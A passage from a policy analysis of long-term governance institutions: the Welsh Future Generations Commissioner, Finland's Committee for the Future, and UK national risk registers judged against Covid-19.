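The second review examined the Welsh Government itself. Howe opened it on 31 January 2022 and published its terms of reference. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 review 2022*, Howe's staff reviewed existing research, analysed government documents and held more than 40 evidence sessions with ministers, civil servants, representatives of public bodies and others. Howe published the report on 12 December 2022. The Minister for Social Justice, Jane Hutt, replied on 17 January 2023 (Welsh Government, 2023).

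After almost a year of work, Howe's only recommendation was that the government write and carry out a plan for continuous learning and improvement in how it applied the Act. The government produced one. More than three years later, the commissioner's office was still helping to monitor it, according to *Cymru Can* (2026), the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' briefing for new ministers.

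The review shows that the commissioner can make ministers open their files and answer questions in public. Policies that changed as a result are much harder to find. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the Senedd committee that section 20 reviews use a lot of resources and that it was unclear whether they had led to any change. Howe replied that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to make a body act. That is plausible, but such cases leave little evidence for others to check. She also asked for a formal power to follow up on reviews and to go to court if a body did not comply.

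### Did the Act stop the M4 relief road?

The best-known claim about the Act's influence is that it stopped a motorway. The M4, the main road between South Wales and England, narrows at the Brynglas Tunnels in Newport and is often congested there. The Welsh Government planned a relief road of about 14 miles, costing around £1.4 billion, which planners called the "black route". It would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a wetland south of the city that contains protected wildlife sites.

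Howe opposed the road during the consultation and at the public inquiry. According to Nation.Cymru, she argued that building it would make a nonsense of the government's sustainability policies, and she proposed spending the money on public transport, walking and cycling instead. The government promoting the road had the same duties under the Act as every other public body. The independent inspector, Bill Wadrup, heard the arguments in 2017 and 2018 and recommended building the road, judging that its benefits outweighed its harms. Neither he nor the government took the Act to rule it out.

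Mark Drakeford, then First Minister, rejected the inspector's advice on the M4 relief road in June 2019 because of the cost and environmental damage, as Mansfield (2026) recalls in *Campaigners condemn Labour's U-turn over M4 relief road*. His cabinet had already decided that the road was not a high enough priority to fund. Drakeford said he would have refused permission even with the money available, because he gave more weight than the inspector did to the harm to the Gwent Levels.

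On Drakeford's own account, cost alone was enough to stop the road, so it would probably have been rejected even without the Act. The Act could still have influenced the cabinet's spending priorities or how much Drakeford valued the wetland. The economist Calvin Jones suggested to the Senedd committee that Drakeford might have deliberately avoided basing the decision on the Act because doing so would have exposed it to a legal challenge, the Caerphilly Observer reported. If so, the Act might have influenced the decision without appearing among the main reasons for it, but Drakeford could have given the same reasons if the Act had no influence.

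The timing suggests that the change of leader mattered more than Howe or the Act. Six months earlier, Drakeford had replaced Carwyn Jones, whose government had promoted the road. The Act was in force and Howe was commissioner under both men. She certainly helped to publicise the environmental case and may have made the decision easier to defend, but the evidence does not support giving her or the Act the main credit.

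Calvin Jones thought a better example was the default 20 mph speed limit that Wales introduced in built-up areas in 2023. He found it hard to imagine Drakeford's government going ahead with such policies without the Act. This is one informed observer's opinion, but it fits the Act's aim of changing how ministers and officials think before they make a proposal.

### What the evaluations found

The Auditor General, the commissioner and the Senedd committee have each assessed the Act since April 2025. The Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, had the most systematic evidence. The Act requires him to examine every public body at least once in each electoral cycle, and *No Time to Lose* (April 2025) draws on about five years of these examinations. He found that the Act was influencing long-term planning and some everyday decisions. But he found bodies that had given it "little or no explicit consideration",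 and said the Act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended", as the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* reported. He said the health system in particular still had progress to make.

Crompton's legal powers limited what he could find out. He told the Senedd committee that he could examine how bodies applied the Act when setting objectives and taking steps to meet them, so he mostly looked at how they set objectives. He wanted a broader duty. He had not tried to assess value for money, and thought doing so would be difficult or even impossible.

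Walker published his own report the same month. His staff analysed the official statistics on the seven goals, spoke to hundreds of people from public bodies, drew on the two section 20 reviews and worked closely with the Auditor General's office. He concluded that public servants strongly supported the Act, but that many bodies did not use their well-being objectives to guide their work. They were also cutting prevention budgets, which he called "an act of collective self-sabotage".

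The statistics are weak evidence of the Act's effect. Walker mentions a 27 percent fall in direct carbon emissions since 2015 and worsening life expectancy. But the emissions figures stop in 2021, when the pandemic was still reducing travel, and emissions also fell elsewhere in the UK. It would be unfair to credit the Act with that fall or to blame it for the life expectancy figures. A better test would compare Wales with similar places that had no such law, but none of the three evaluations did this.

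Walker's office also counts how many of the report's 50 recommendations public bodies have taken up. By July 2026, 50 of the 56 bodies had responded, and the office classed 22 percent of the recommendations as adopted and another 30 percent as accepted. The office was measuring its own success, and some of these commitments were modest. The clearest improvement was that all 13 public services boards, which bring together the main public bodies in each area, were working on climate risk assessments, compared with about half before the report. These assessments are a necessary step towards protecting people from floods, but they provide no protection by themselves.

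The Senedd committee had six members from four parties. Between May and December 2025, they received 59 written submissions, questioned witnesses at five meetings and gathered the views of nearly 350 citizens. In their March 2026 report, they found good practice in some places but slow progress overall. The chair, Jenny Rathbone, said that public bodies were "still reaching for short-term fixes", according to the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026).

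Few of the citizens had heard of the Act. They liked its aims once someone explained them, but many thought public bodies held consultations for show. A watchdog can do little to help voters judge politicians if most voters do not know what standard politicians are supposed to meet.

The committee's witnesses disagreed about whether the Act should have stronger enforcement. Environmental groups pointed out that nobody had successfully used it to challenge a public body's decision. Walker said the only way to enforce it was judicial review, which was difficult and costly. Others, including several health bodies, feared that penalties would replace cooperation with box-ticking. Howe and Crompton broadly supported the existing approach. Hutt, by then the responsible cabinet secretary, said the lack of legally enforceable rights was an "intentional policy choice".

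The committee took a middle position and recommended that the government consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges. That would make the commissioner's threats more credible, but the duties would still be vague. A judge would have to decide whether a council had considered the long term, and the council could usually produce a document showing that it had.

### A dispute over money for prevention

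The disagreement most relevant to long-horizon risks was about the budget. Walker wanted the Welsh Government to reserve money for prevention and increase the amount over time. Crompton urged ministers to find more ways to encourage such spending, including protecting it at local level. Neither had to stand for election, and both were asking for the kind of spending that elected governments are thought to neglect.

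The government rejected both recommendations. It argued that reserving money would reduce councils' freedom to manage their budgets, and that prevention was very hard to separate fairly from other services. These objections are reasonable. Improving a school sports hall might prevent heart disease, but it would be strange to count the whole cost as prevention. However, Crompton's recommendation also included better information about how much public bodies spend on prevention and what it achieves, which would not have reduced anyone's freedom.

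A week after the committee reported, Hutt (2026) said in *Written statement Welsh Government response recommendations Future Generations Report 2025* that the Act "underpins everything we do in Welsh Government". Ministers could say this sincerely and still refuse to bind their budgets. Jacobs and Matthews's results on trust funds suggest that reserving money might have been more popular than ministers assumed.

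### Who pays for the commissioner's reviews

Calvin Jones told the committee that the commissioner's office receives £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. That is about five pence for every £1,000 of public spending. This ratio shows why the office can examine only a few decisions in depth, but it does not mean the budget is too small, since an auditor also costs far less than the organisation being audited.

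A change in accounting rules has made the problem worse. Section 20 reviews cost extra, and the office used to save money in some years to pay for reviews in others. Walker told the committee that the new rules don't allow him to hold reserves, so he may have to ask ministers for more money whenever he wants to conduct a large review, even if those ministers are the subject of the review, as they were in 2022.

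The committee called this situation "unacceptable" and asked the government to fix it before the Senedd dissolved in April 2026. It also wanted the next government to consider a more lasting reform, under which the Senedd would appoint and fund the commissioner. The committee hoped the law would be in place by early 2029, in time for Walker's successor.

The reform would make the office more independent of ministers, but not of the Senedd's elected members. A government with a secure majority could still influence the office's budget and the commissioner's appointment. But members would have to make those decisions more openly, and opposition parties would have a reason to defend an office that scrutinises the government.

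The Senedd's terms shortened from five years to four in 2026, so the commissioner and the Auditor General will have to produce their pre-election reports more often. The committee expected this to leave them less time for other work. Hutt thought more frequent reports might help by adding urgency, but acknowledged that they could require more resources.

Despite the funding rule, Walker announced a third review, on energy, on 15 July 2026. According to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026), it will examine how ministers and public bodies can plan energy policy and infrastructure to serve current and future generations better. Energy suits the office well because power lines and wind farms last for decades, but it is too early to tell whether this review can achieve more than the first two.

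### How much of the work concerns catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is a small part of the commissioner's work, and the Act does not mention it separately. The Act's goal of "a resilient Wales" refers mainly to healthy ecosystems and the ability to adapt to changes such as global warming. The commissioner's five missions are carrying out the Act, climate and nature, health, culture and the Welsh language, and the economy. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) follows the same pattern, with extra chapters on food and AI.

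Climate change is the exception, because it is both a long-horizon catastrophic risk and one of the office's priorities. Food may be becoming a second exception. Walker wants a national plan for food resilience, and 15 of the 22 Welsh councils have accepted that they need a local one. His office is helping three of them. *New Welsh Government urged to focus on long-term action over quick wins* (Gregory, 2026) reports that in May 2026 he also urged the new Senedd to protect people from future crises in food, energy, nature and public health.

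Other dangers get less attention. When Walker writes about prevention, he usually means preventing common illnesses and other everyday problems before they overwhelm public services. Ministers and health bodies are responsible for pandemic planning. On AI, he has called for a pause on data centres, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*. The UK government is responsible for defence and nuclear power, so a Welsh commissioner could do little about them.

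Improving general well-being may itself help protect people in a catastrophe, because a healthier population with better-funded public services and more trust between neighbours would probably cope better with a pandemic or a long power cut. The Lords committee made a similar argument when it recommended general resilience. But some precautions, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, do little for well-being until an emergency happens, and an office that judges public bodies by annual progress towards seven goals has little reason to ask about them.

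The broad mandate makes this worse. The commissioner's recommendations also cover the living wage, the arts and public participation. These may all deserve attention, but they compete with rare disasters for a small staff's time. Many groups that see an immediate benefit in being on the agenda can still press an unelected official to include them.

### The government elected in 2026

Plaid Cymru, a party that favours Welsh independence, formed a government after the May 2026 election, and its leader, Rhun ap Iorwerth, became First Minister. In *A Warning from the Future*, Walker (2026) urged the new ministers to think about the next 100 years rather than their first 100 days. They had six months to set their own well-being objectives under the Act.

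Plaid Cymru's manifesto promised to review the Act and work with the commissioner to make sure it "delivers meaningful, measurable change". The Senedd committee wanted draft findings by June 2027, which would leave time to change the law before the next election in 2030. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the review had begun. Walker also asked the new government to respond to his 2025 recommendations by 1 November.

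Ministers moved faster on roads, and on 6 October 2026 they restarted planning for a third bridge over the Menai Strait, which separates Anglesey from the mainland, and announced an 18-month study of ways to relieve the M4 at Newport (Nation.Cymru, *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study*, 2026). In *In search of the least best solution*, Ames (2026) quotes a BBC report that ministers ruled out the black route but that the study could still lead to a new motorway or wider tunnels. Ames also points out that an earlier review for the government did not consider tolls or road-use charges because ministers were not pursuing them.

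The study went ahead even though Walker had urged ministers, hours before the announcement, not to "take Wales backwards", citing the summer's extreme heat and wildfires (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*).

Labour, whose government under Drakeford had cancelled the relief road seven years earlier, now wanted one too. Its new leader in Wales, Ken Skates, backed an amended version of the black route, and on 21 October the party asked the Senedd to call for work to begin. Groves (2026), in *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans*, described the criticism that followed. No change to the Act since 2019 had made a motorway easier to justify, and the commissioner still opposed one, but Labour's successor in government was again considering a new road.

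## Finland's Committee for the Future

Finland's parliament, the Eduskunta, gives some of its members a job similar to the Welsh commissioner's. The 17 members of its Committee for the Future face re-election like other MPs, but their task protects them from some of the usual pressures. The committee does not handle bills or budgets. Other committees spend most of their time on government bills, and parties expect their MPs to follow the party line.

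Politicians may neglect the future because voters can remove them, or because the daily work of parliament leaves them no time to think about it. The committee is a test of the second explanation. If that explanation is right, some elected politicians should take a longer view when they have time and no party line to follow. But parties leave the committee's members alone largely because little depends on what they decide.

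### A committee born in a recession

In the early 1990s the collapse of the Soviet Union, a major trading partner, helped push Finland into its worst recession. In *The Model for Parliaments in the Future?*, Arter (2000) traces the committee to two MPs from the Helsinki University of Technology, Eero Paloheimo of the Greens and the conservative Martti Tiuri. Paloheimo entered parliament in 1987 complaining that politics was too short-sighted. By 1992 he had persuaded a record 167 of the 200 MPs to sign a proposed constitutional amendment. It would have required each new government to present its plans for the long-term future alongside its legislative programme.

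The Constitutional Law Committee rejected the amendment, partly because it would be exceptional to require a government to report on plans beyond its own term of office, as Paloheimo wanted. In October 1992 MPs voted 96–54 for a compromise that left the constitution unchanged but asked the government to consider binding rules for a report on the future at least once every electoral term. The first report came in 1993, and parliament set up a temporary committee to respond to it.

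Many MPs thought the committee unnecessary. They argued that parliament's job was to pass laws and approve budgets, and that the existing committees could think about the long term themselves. An experienced colleague advised one new MP not to seek a seat on it, calling it "a bit of a hoo-ha committee". In December 1999 the Constitutional Law Committee voted 13–4 against making the Committee for the Future permanent, but the full parliament overruled that decision by 96 votes to 73. Esko Aho, whose government had written the first report on the future, voted against making the committee permanent.

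The members were never completely free from party discipline. While preparing its first reply, the committee settled a dispute about family planning in development aid by tossing a coin, and it avoided taking a position on new nuclear power plants. The subject was well suited to the committee, since a nuclear plant runs for decades and its waste lasts far longer, but a firm position would have divided the members along party lines.

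### From a government report to a resolution

Once each electoral term, the government sends parliament a report on the long-term future. The prime minister and cabinet choose the theme, though the committee lobbies them about it. In 1999 the committee asked for a report on the information society, but the next one, in 2001, was about population and work. After receiving the report, the committee hears dozens of experts, mostly academics, and writes a reply about as long as the report.

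The most important part of the reply is a short list of resolutions. Once the full parliament approves them, they become instructions to the government, which must report every year on what it has done. Maria Höyssä, the committee's permanent adviser, calls them its most powerful weapon in the Rathenau Instituut interview *Our foreign partners (6)*. According to Koskimaa and Raunio (2020), in *Encouraging a longer time horizon*, resolutions stay in force until the committee withdraws them, even after an election. *Proactive parliaments*, a case study from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, describes them as lasting only for the government's term. Recent practice fits Koskimaa and Raunio's account better, because officials prepared the government's 2025 report the way parliament had requested before the 2023 election.

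This modestly helps Finland keep attention on a problem from one government to the next. However, many resolutions are abstract and divide responsibility among several ministries, so it is hard to tell whether anyone has carried them out.

The timing further weakens the committee's resolutions. The committee usually finishes its reply at the end of the electoral term, when MPs are busy and have little time to debate a long document. The ministers who receive the resolutions may leave office within months. A late reply can still influence the next government's choice of theme, but the people who wrote the original report may have lost power by then.

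### What the committee has changed

Koskimaa and Raunio studied the committee through parliamentary documents and 14 interviews in spring 2019. Six were with current or former members and chairs, seven with senior parliamentary officials and one with a senior official from the prime minister's office. They chose people who knew the committee well, which was sensible for learning how it works but left out most of the MPs and ministers it is supposed to influence.

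Between 2000 and 2018 the committee issued 82 statements, mostly to other committees. Only one dealt with legislation, and the rest responded to budgets, annual reports and similar documents. The committee averaged 4.3 statements a year, compared with an average of 19.6 for all committees between 2009 and 2017. The low number was partly deliberate, because many members saw statements as a distraction from their own projects.

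Those projects led to most of the committee's 76 publications over the same period. Subjects range from nanotechnology to local democracy, and *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026) continued the committee's series on new technologies. With a research budget of only about €70,000 a year, the committee relies heavily on outside experts. More than a third of the 76 publications ran to well over 100 pages, and few MPs outside the committee have time to read such long reports. Höyssä says their main purpose is to inform the committee's own members.

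Koskimaa and Raunio's interviewees did remember some successes, naming reports on welfare reform, digital education and population whose ideas later appeared in government programmes. But Arter had found that the committee and the government consulted largely the same experts, so an idea could reach both independently.

Koskimaa and Raunio (2024), in *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*, returned to the question with 18 interviews. They describe three ways the committee could influence policy: bringing more people into official thinking about the future, exposing the government's long-term plans to scrutiny, and involving citizens. They conclude that its direct effects on policy have been "selective at best", but they are more confident that it has changed how the government studies the future. For example, the prime minister's office used to write the reports largely by itself,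 until a resolution led it to draw more on the ministries' work.

One interviewee contrasted this continuity with Sweden, where new governments had usually stopped their predecessors' work on the long-term future. Finland's system has lasted, but there is much less evidence that it changes what the government does, and better studies of the future can't protect people without that change.

Climate policy shows how hard it is to isolate the committee's contribution. The government's 2009 report on a carbon-neutral future aimed to cut Finland's emissions by at least 80 percent from 1990 levels by 2050. That target remained in place after an election and became law in the Climate Change Act of 2015, much as Paloheimo had hoped.

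The committee deserves little of the credit, though, because ministers had chosen the theme and the target before it replied. European Union leaders also endorsed cuts of 80 to 95 percent for developed countries in 2009, so Finland might well have adopted the target without any report on the future. Arter had raised a similar difficulty in 2000. Finnish policymakers may have been paying more attention to the environment by then, but other changes could also explain this: the Greens had joined the government, ministries had to write their own long-term strategies, and Finland had signed international agreements.

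### Four prime ministers

The committee's supporters often point to its members' careers. Koskimaa and Raunio found that four of the six prime ministers appointed since 2000 had served on it, a high proportion given that only 17 of the 200 MPs belong to it at any one time.

Six prime ministers' careers are too few to show that serving on the committee helps anyone become prime minister. Membership changes, so many more MPs serve at some point than at any one time, which makes it less surprising that some later become prime minister. If a quarter of the MPs with a realistic chance of becoming prime minister had once been members, and membership made no difference to their chances, at least four of six prime ministers would be former members about 4 percent of the time. If the share were 40 percent, this would happen about 18 percent of the time.

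The more important question is whether serving on the committee changed how prime ministers governed. Jyrki Katainen, prime minister from 2011 to 2014, said that his two terms on it "left a powerful mark" and affected his later priorities, but he was speaking at the committee's 25th anniversary, where praise is expected. Juha Sipilä, a member before he led the government from 2015 to 2019, started policies on subjects he had worked on in the committee. This is better evidence because it concerns what he did in office.

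Both men might have had these interests even without the committee. Twelve of the 17 members answered a questionnaire from Arter in January 2000, and about two-thirds of the respondents had actively sought their seats. Katainen, then 28, told Arter that he had wanted the committee's "intellectual, value-oriented work", so he was evidently curious about long-term questions before he joined.

Ambition is a less convincing explanation for why people joined. Half of Arter's respondents thought other MPs saw the committee as low in status, and none thought they saw it as high. But members also sit on at least one ordinary committee, so an ambitious MP could join without giving up a more powerful position. The committee probably attracted curious politicians more than ambitious ones, but curious politicians might have thought about the future without it.

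Finnish parties ask their MPs which committees they would like to join, and some MPs presumably miss out. Researchers could remove much of the self-selection by comparing the later votes and speeches of MPs who wanted a seat and got one with those of MPs who were turned down. Parties do not assign seats by lottery, so this test would be weaker than Titiunik's study of American state senators, but it would be much stronger evidence than a list of prime ministers.

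Influence through members' later careers is also slow and uncertain. A member may need ten years to reach high office, and will then face the usual electoral pressures. For example, a prime minister who once studied the costs of an ageing population would still need pensioners' votes.

### Influence and survival

Koskimaa and Raunio suggest one could see the committee as a "harmless sideshow", and think its harmlessness helps explain why it has lasted. MPs could abolish it simply by changing parliament's rules of procedure, but it threatens no party or other committee, it brings Finland admiration from abroad, and few politicians want to be seen opposing the future.

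In *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* (2023), Koskimaa and Raunio extend this argument to other countries. They emailed a survey to all 192 national legislatures, and after only 16 percent responded, they checked every parliament's website. They found eight future committees (in Finland, Chile, Brazil, Austria, Iceland, the Philippines, Lithuania and Uruguay) and two parliamentary research centres (in Estonia and South Korea). They then interviewed ten MPs and officials with long experience of these bodies.

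Almost all the bodies chose their own subjects, worked across party lines and had little direct effect on laws. Koskimaa and Raunio also identified three that had failed. Two were the Israeli and Hungarian commissioners, who could delay decisions and lost their powers within about five years. The third, a purely advisory commission created by Argentina's Senate in 2019, lasted only a few months. Koskimaa and Raunio conclude that such a body cannot both survive for long and have much conventional legislative influence.

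The pattern is suggestive, since both bodies with strong powers failed, compared with one of the eleven weaker ones. But the two strong bodies were also the only ones that depended on a single commissioner, so their power may not have been why they failed. Argentina's commission was weak and failed even sooner. Seven of the ten survivors dated from 2015 or later, so most had not yet lasted much longer than the Israeli and Hungarian offices did. Koskimaa and Raunio also inferred influence mainly from each body's tasks and about one interview per country, and did not measure the bodies' effect on policy.

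Some newer committees are more involved in legislation than Finland's. The table draws on the Inter-Parliamentary Union's account and includes a committee in Paraguay that was formed too late for Koskimaa and Raunio's comparison.

| Country | Committee created | Role in legislation | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1993 | Gives statements to other committees, rarely on bills | Resolutions on how the government studies the future |
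| Chile | 2012 | Reviews bills | Helped to pass the 2018 law that created a science ministry |
| Iceland | 2018, in parliament since 2021 | Gives opinions but does not handle bills | Reviewed the government's plan for artificial intelligence |
| Lithuania | 2020 | Reviews and proposes legislation | A resolution on energy independence, which the energy ministry answered with a plan for public buildings |
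| Paraguay | 2023 | Gives opinions on bills | Opinions on 9 of the 28 bills and policies it received in 2023–24 |

An organisation of parliaments has some reason to present its members' work favourably, and none of these examples shows what would have happened without the committee. Still, Chile's committee has helped to pass a significant law and has survived for well over a decade. Perhaps the power to obstruct their decisions is what provokes other politicians, and a committee can do ordinary legislative work more safely than the Finnish experience suggests.

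### The committee in 2026

The government's 2025 report described four possible worlds in 2045, ranging from one of cooperation to one that is falling apart. The committee (Tulevaisuusvaliokunta) responded on 22 April 2026 in *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp*. The experts it consulted praised the quality of the government's work, but many noticed that the report gave no probabilities. The report also did not separate almost certain developments from unlikely but very serious ones.

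The committee also noted that the report treated epidemics, volcanic eruptions and solar storms as "wild cards", somewhat detached from the main analysis. For catastrophic risks, this is the most valuable criticism in the reply. Even if the chance of a severe pandemic starting in any given year is 2 percent, the chance of one starting within twenty years is about one in three, so a government planning for 2045 should not treat it as a surprise.

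During the parliamentary debate, recorded in Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd* (2026), MPs heard that the committee agreed with the experts on the need for more systematic probabilities. Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan kirjelmä EK 25/2026 vp* (2026) lists the eight resolutions that parliament adopted on 27 May, but none requires such probabilities or mentions epidemics. In one, parliament tells the government to prepare better for changes from AI and for uncertainty and continuing crises in general. Ministers could satisfy that with almost any new programme. The committee noticed an important weakness but left it out of the resolutions, the only part of the reply on which the government must report back.

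Two of the other resolutions are more definite. One asks the government to promote a law on responsibility between generations, a constraining device somewhat like the Welsh Act. In 2024 the committee had suggested considering such a law, and an expert group at the education ministry has since proposed one. Some of the committee's witnesses warned that a weak law might change nothing. They also worried that a single official or court might take a one-sided view of what future people need, and wanted parliament to keep a role.

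The other resolution tries to solve the problem of timing by asking the government to publish its broad scenarios about a year before each election, so that parties can use them in their manifestos and coalition negotiations. The new government would choose a priority during those negotiations and report on it at the start of the term, while it still had time to act. This plan tries to make long-term policy part of the negotiations that follow elections, rather than shield it from elections.

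Better timing will not help much if the reports remain separate from the budget. Several ministries told the committee that they produced plenty of information about the future but did not systematically use it when allocating money. Finland had large emergency stockpiles when Covid-19 arrived, but a separate agency maintained them.

The committee also has to compete for its members' time. Arter mentioned problems with attendance in the 1990s, and they have not disappeared. On 25 February 2026, only four members were present at the start of a meeting on the government's report, too few for a quorum (Tulevaisuusvaliokunta, *Pöytäkirja TuVP 6/2026 vp*, 2026). Several more arrived later, and twelve had been present at the start of the previous meeting (Tulevaisuusvaliokunta, *Pöytäkirja TuVP 5/2026 vp*, 2026). Other Finnish committees may have similar trouble, but MPs have less reason to be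 on time for a meeting that does not decide on a bill.

Finland's next election is due in April 2027. In October 2026 the finance ministry presented around 400 options for spending cuts and tax rises to inform the coalition negotiations after the election, according to Helsinki Times' *Finland proposes cuts to child benefits, pensions and education to reduce debt* (2026). The savings could reach €11 billion, so any party that wants to spend more on distant risks will have to argue for it while the other parties look for cuts.

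## National risk registers and the test of Covid-19

The experts who advised Finland's Committee for the Future complained that the government's scenarios lacked probabilities. British officials have estimated the probabilities of disasters since 2005, when they wrote the first National Risk Assessment, which was classified. They published the first National Risk Register in 2008. Civil servants write both, so Covid-19 tested how well people who never face voters can foresee a catastrophe, and whether foresight leads to preparation.

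Much of what the public knows about the classified assessments comes from *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Heather Hallett, a retired judge, had legal powers to demand documents and sworn testimony. Her team obtained more than 200 witness statements, called 68 witnesses and found over 18,000 relevant documents.

### How officials score a risk

Each risk belongs to a government department, whose officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario and estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The Department of Health and Social Care is responsible for pandemics. Before Covid-19, the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat combined the departments' work into an assessment for ministers to approve. In October 2013, for example, Mark Walport, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, wrote to the prime minister, David Cameron, recommending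 that he approve that year's assessment.

Officials then place each scenario on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. In the 2023 public register, the lowest likelihood level is a chance below 0.2 percent and the highest is above 25 percent. For accidents and natural hazards, this is the chance over five years. The impact score combines deaths with other harms, such as economic losses and damage to public services.

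Pandemic influenza shows how the scoring works. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that a flu pandemic had a 3 percent chance of starting in any year and could kill 750,000 people in the reasonable worst case. A 3 percent yearly chance is about 14 percent over five years (1 − 0.97⁵), which scores 4 out of 5 for likelihood on the 2023 scale. The deaths alone would justify a 5 for impact, so pandemic flu is near the top corner of the grid.

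But the two numbers refer to different events. Officials based the 3 percent on the three flu pandemics of the twentieth century, which by Hallett's figures killed about 228,000, 5,000 and 37,500 people in the UK. That is an average of roughly 2,700 deaths a year over the century. Multiplying 3 percent by 750,000 gives 22,500 a year, more than eight times as many, because it treats every pandemic as the worst case. The population has grown since 1918, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. The grid could badly mislead a minister who used it to compare pandemics with floods.

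The impact scale also hides differences among the worst disasters. In the 2023 register, any emergency that kills more than 1,000 people gets the top score for deaths. A disaster with 1,500 deaths therefore scores the same on this measure as the register's pandemic scenario, in which up to 840,000 people die.

The time window matters even more for long-horizon risks. The table shows the chance of at least one disaster for four hypothetical hazards.

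| Yearly chance | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.9% | 14% | 78% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% now, doubling every ten years | 0.2% | 0.6% | 35% |

The last two hazards look almost identical over five years, but over fifty years the growing one is about seven times as likely to cause a disaster. Even if an official scores both correctly over five years, a minister who reads the scores will not learn that the growing hazard needs attention now.

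Until 2019 the UK government produced two assessments. The National Risk Assessment covered domestic emergencies, including most infectious diseases, over the next five years, while the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) covered broader threats over the next twenty. The Secretariat merged them in 2019 and kept the NSRA name. In its formal reply to Hallett, the UK Government (2025) describes the current NSRA as covering the next two to five years.

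Officials also leave out risks they consider too unlikely. In 2014 and 2016 they excluded anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. This generous threshold easily includes a disaster expected once in 10,000 years, but it excludes a hazard with a yearly chance of 1 in 200,000. If such a hazard would kill 30 million people, the expected loss is 150 lives a year. A transport accident that kills 100 people once every twenty years would qualify for the assessment, even though its expected loss is only 5 lives a year.

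The UK government now deals separately with slow dangers, such as climate change and resistance to antibiotics, which it calls "chronic risks". In July 2025 it published an analysis of 26 of them, according to *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), the Cabinet Office's update on what the government had done since its reply to the Inquiry. This is an improvement, because officials no longer have to describe a gradual change as if it were a sudden emergency. But a minister still has to decide how to divide money between chronic risks and sudden emergencies.

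### Outside authors in the Netherlands

In Britain, the department that would have to manage a disaster also estimates how bad it would be. The Dutch government relies more on outsiders, commissioning its national risk assessment from a network of analysts that includes the public health institute RIVM, the research organisation TNO and Clingendael, a think tank on international relations. They write the scenarios, score them against several national interests and publish much of their reasoning. Ministers then decide how to respond.

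RIVM is part of the health ministry, so the analysts are not fully independent, but they have less reason than a British department to present a risk as under control. Publishing the reasoning also lets other experts find mistakes.

Using outside authors did not give the Netherlands a much better forecast of Covid-19, however. The Dutch assessment of 2016 also treated influenza as the main pandemic threat, and Dutch care homes ran short of protective equipment in spring 2020. Outside authors can correct a department's bias in its own favour, but they are less likely to correct a belief that specialists in most countries share.

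### Two scenarios with nothing between them

Before Covid-19, British officials' two main scenarios for infectious disease were a flu pandemic and an outbreak of a new disease other than flu. Hallett reports the figures from three classified assessments.

| Assessment | Flu pandemic: deaths | Flu pandemic: people ill | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: people ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
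| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The 2017 public register's estimate for a new disease was even more optimistic, at up to 100 deaths. Official figures put UK deaths involving Covid-19 at over 235,000 by the end of 2023, more than 2,000 times the register's upper limit.

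The forecast looks much better when judged by the flu scenario instead. In that scenario, officials assumed that nobody would take measures to slow the disease. Hallett gives estimates that Covid-19 killed between 0.67 and 1.18 percent of the people it infected. At those rates, between about 400,000 and 710,000 people would have died if 90 percent of a population of 67 million had caught it. Officials had therefore foreseen a pandemic of roughly the right size but had attributed it to flu.

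That mistake mattered because officials made a different assumption about control in each scenario. They assumed that basic contact tracing would contain a new disease, but that flu would spread through the population whatever they did, so they planned for its consequences. Nobody planned for an outbreak as large as pandemic flu that contact tracing might still help to control. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, the national public health agency, said it had never planned for more than a few hundred cases. He recalled no discussion before Covid-19 of the need for a mass response.

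The figure of 200 deaths came from advice that the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, a group of government advisers, gave in February 2013. The committee used data from the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 and considered a new outbreak likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The Department of Health and Social Care still adopted SARS as its worst case, and the assessment put the possible deaths from a new disease at 200.

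The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the NSRA's methods in 2021, recommended giving less weight to likelihood and concentrating on impact and preparedness. Hallett agrees, and the UK Government has promised to test this approach by 2026. The change is well justified, since estimates of the likelihood of rare events are often little better than guesses. But it would not have corrected the forecast for new diseases on its own, because officials already thought such an outbreak likely and misjudged its impact. The Academy's other main proposal, to write several scenarios for each risk, addresses that failure more directly.

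Katharine Hammond, who led the Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. She thought it better to build general capabilities and adapt them. The UK Government still uses a reasonable worst case as its benchmark for those capabilities, though it requires departments to consider variations. Staff time was limited, but even one extra scenario, for a severe pandemic other than flu, would have exposed the gap.

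Hallett rejects some witnesses' claim that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause severe disease in people. Hindsight can make us judge officials too harshly, since SARS had killed 774 people worldwide and MERS 866, and most Western experts thought flu the greatest danger. But officials only needed to allow that some disease other than flu might spread widely, without predicting a coronavirus, and the advisers' 2013 warning had left that possibility open.

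### A plan that nobody could find

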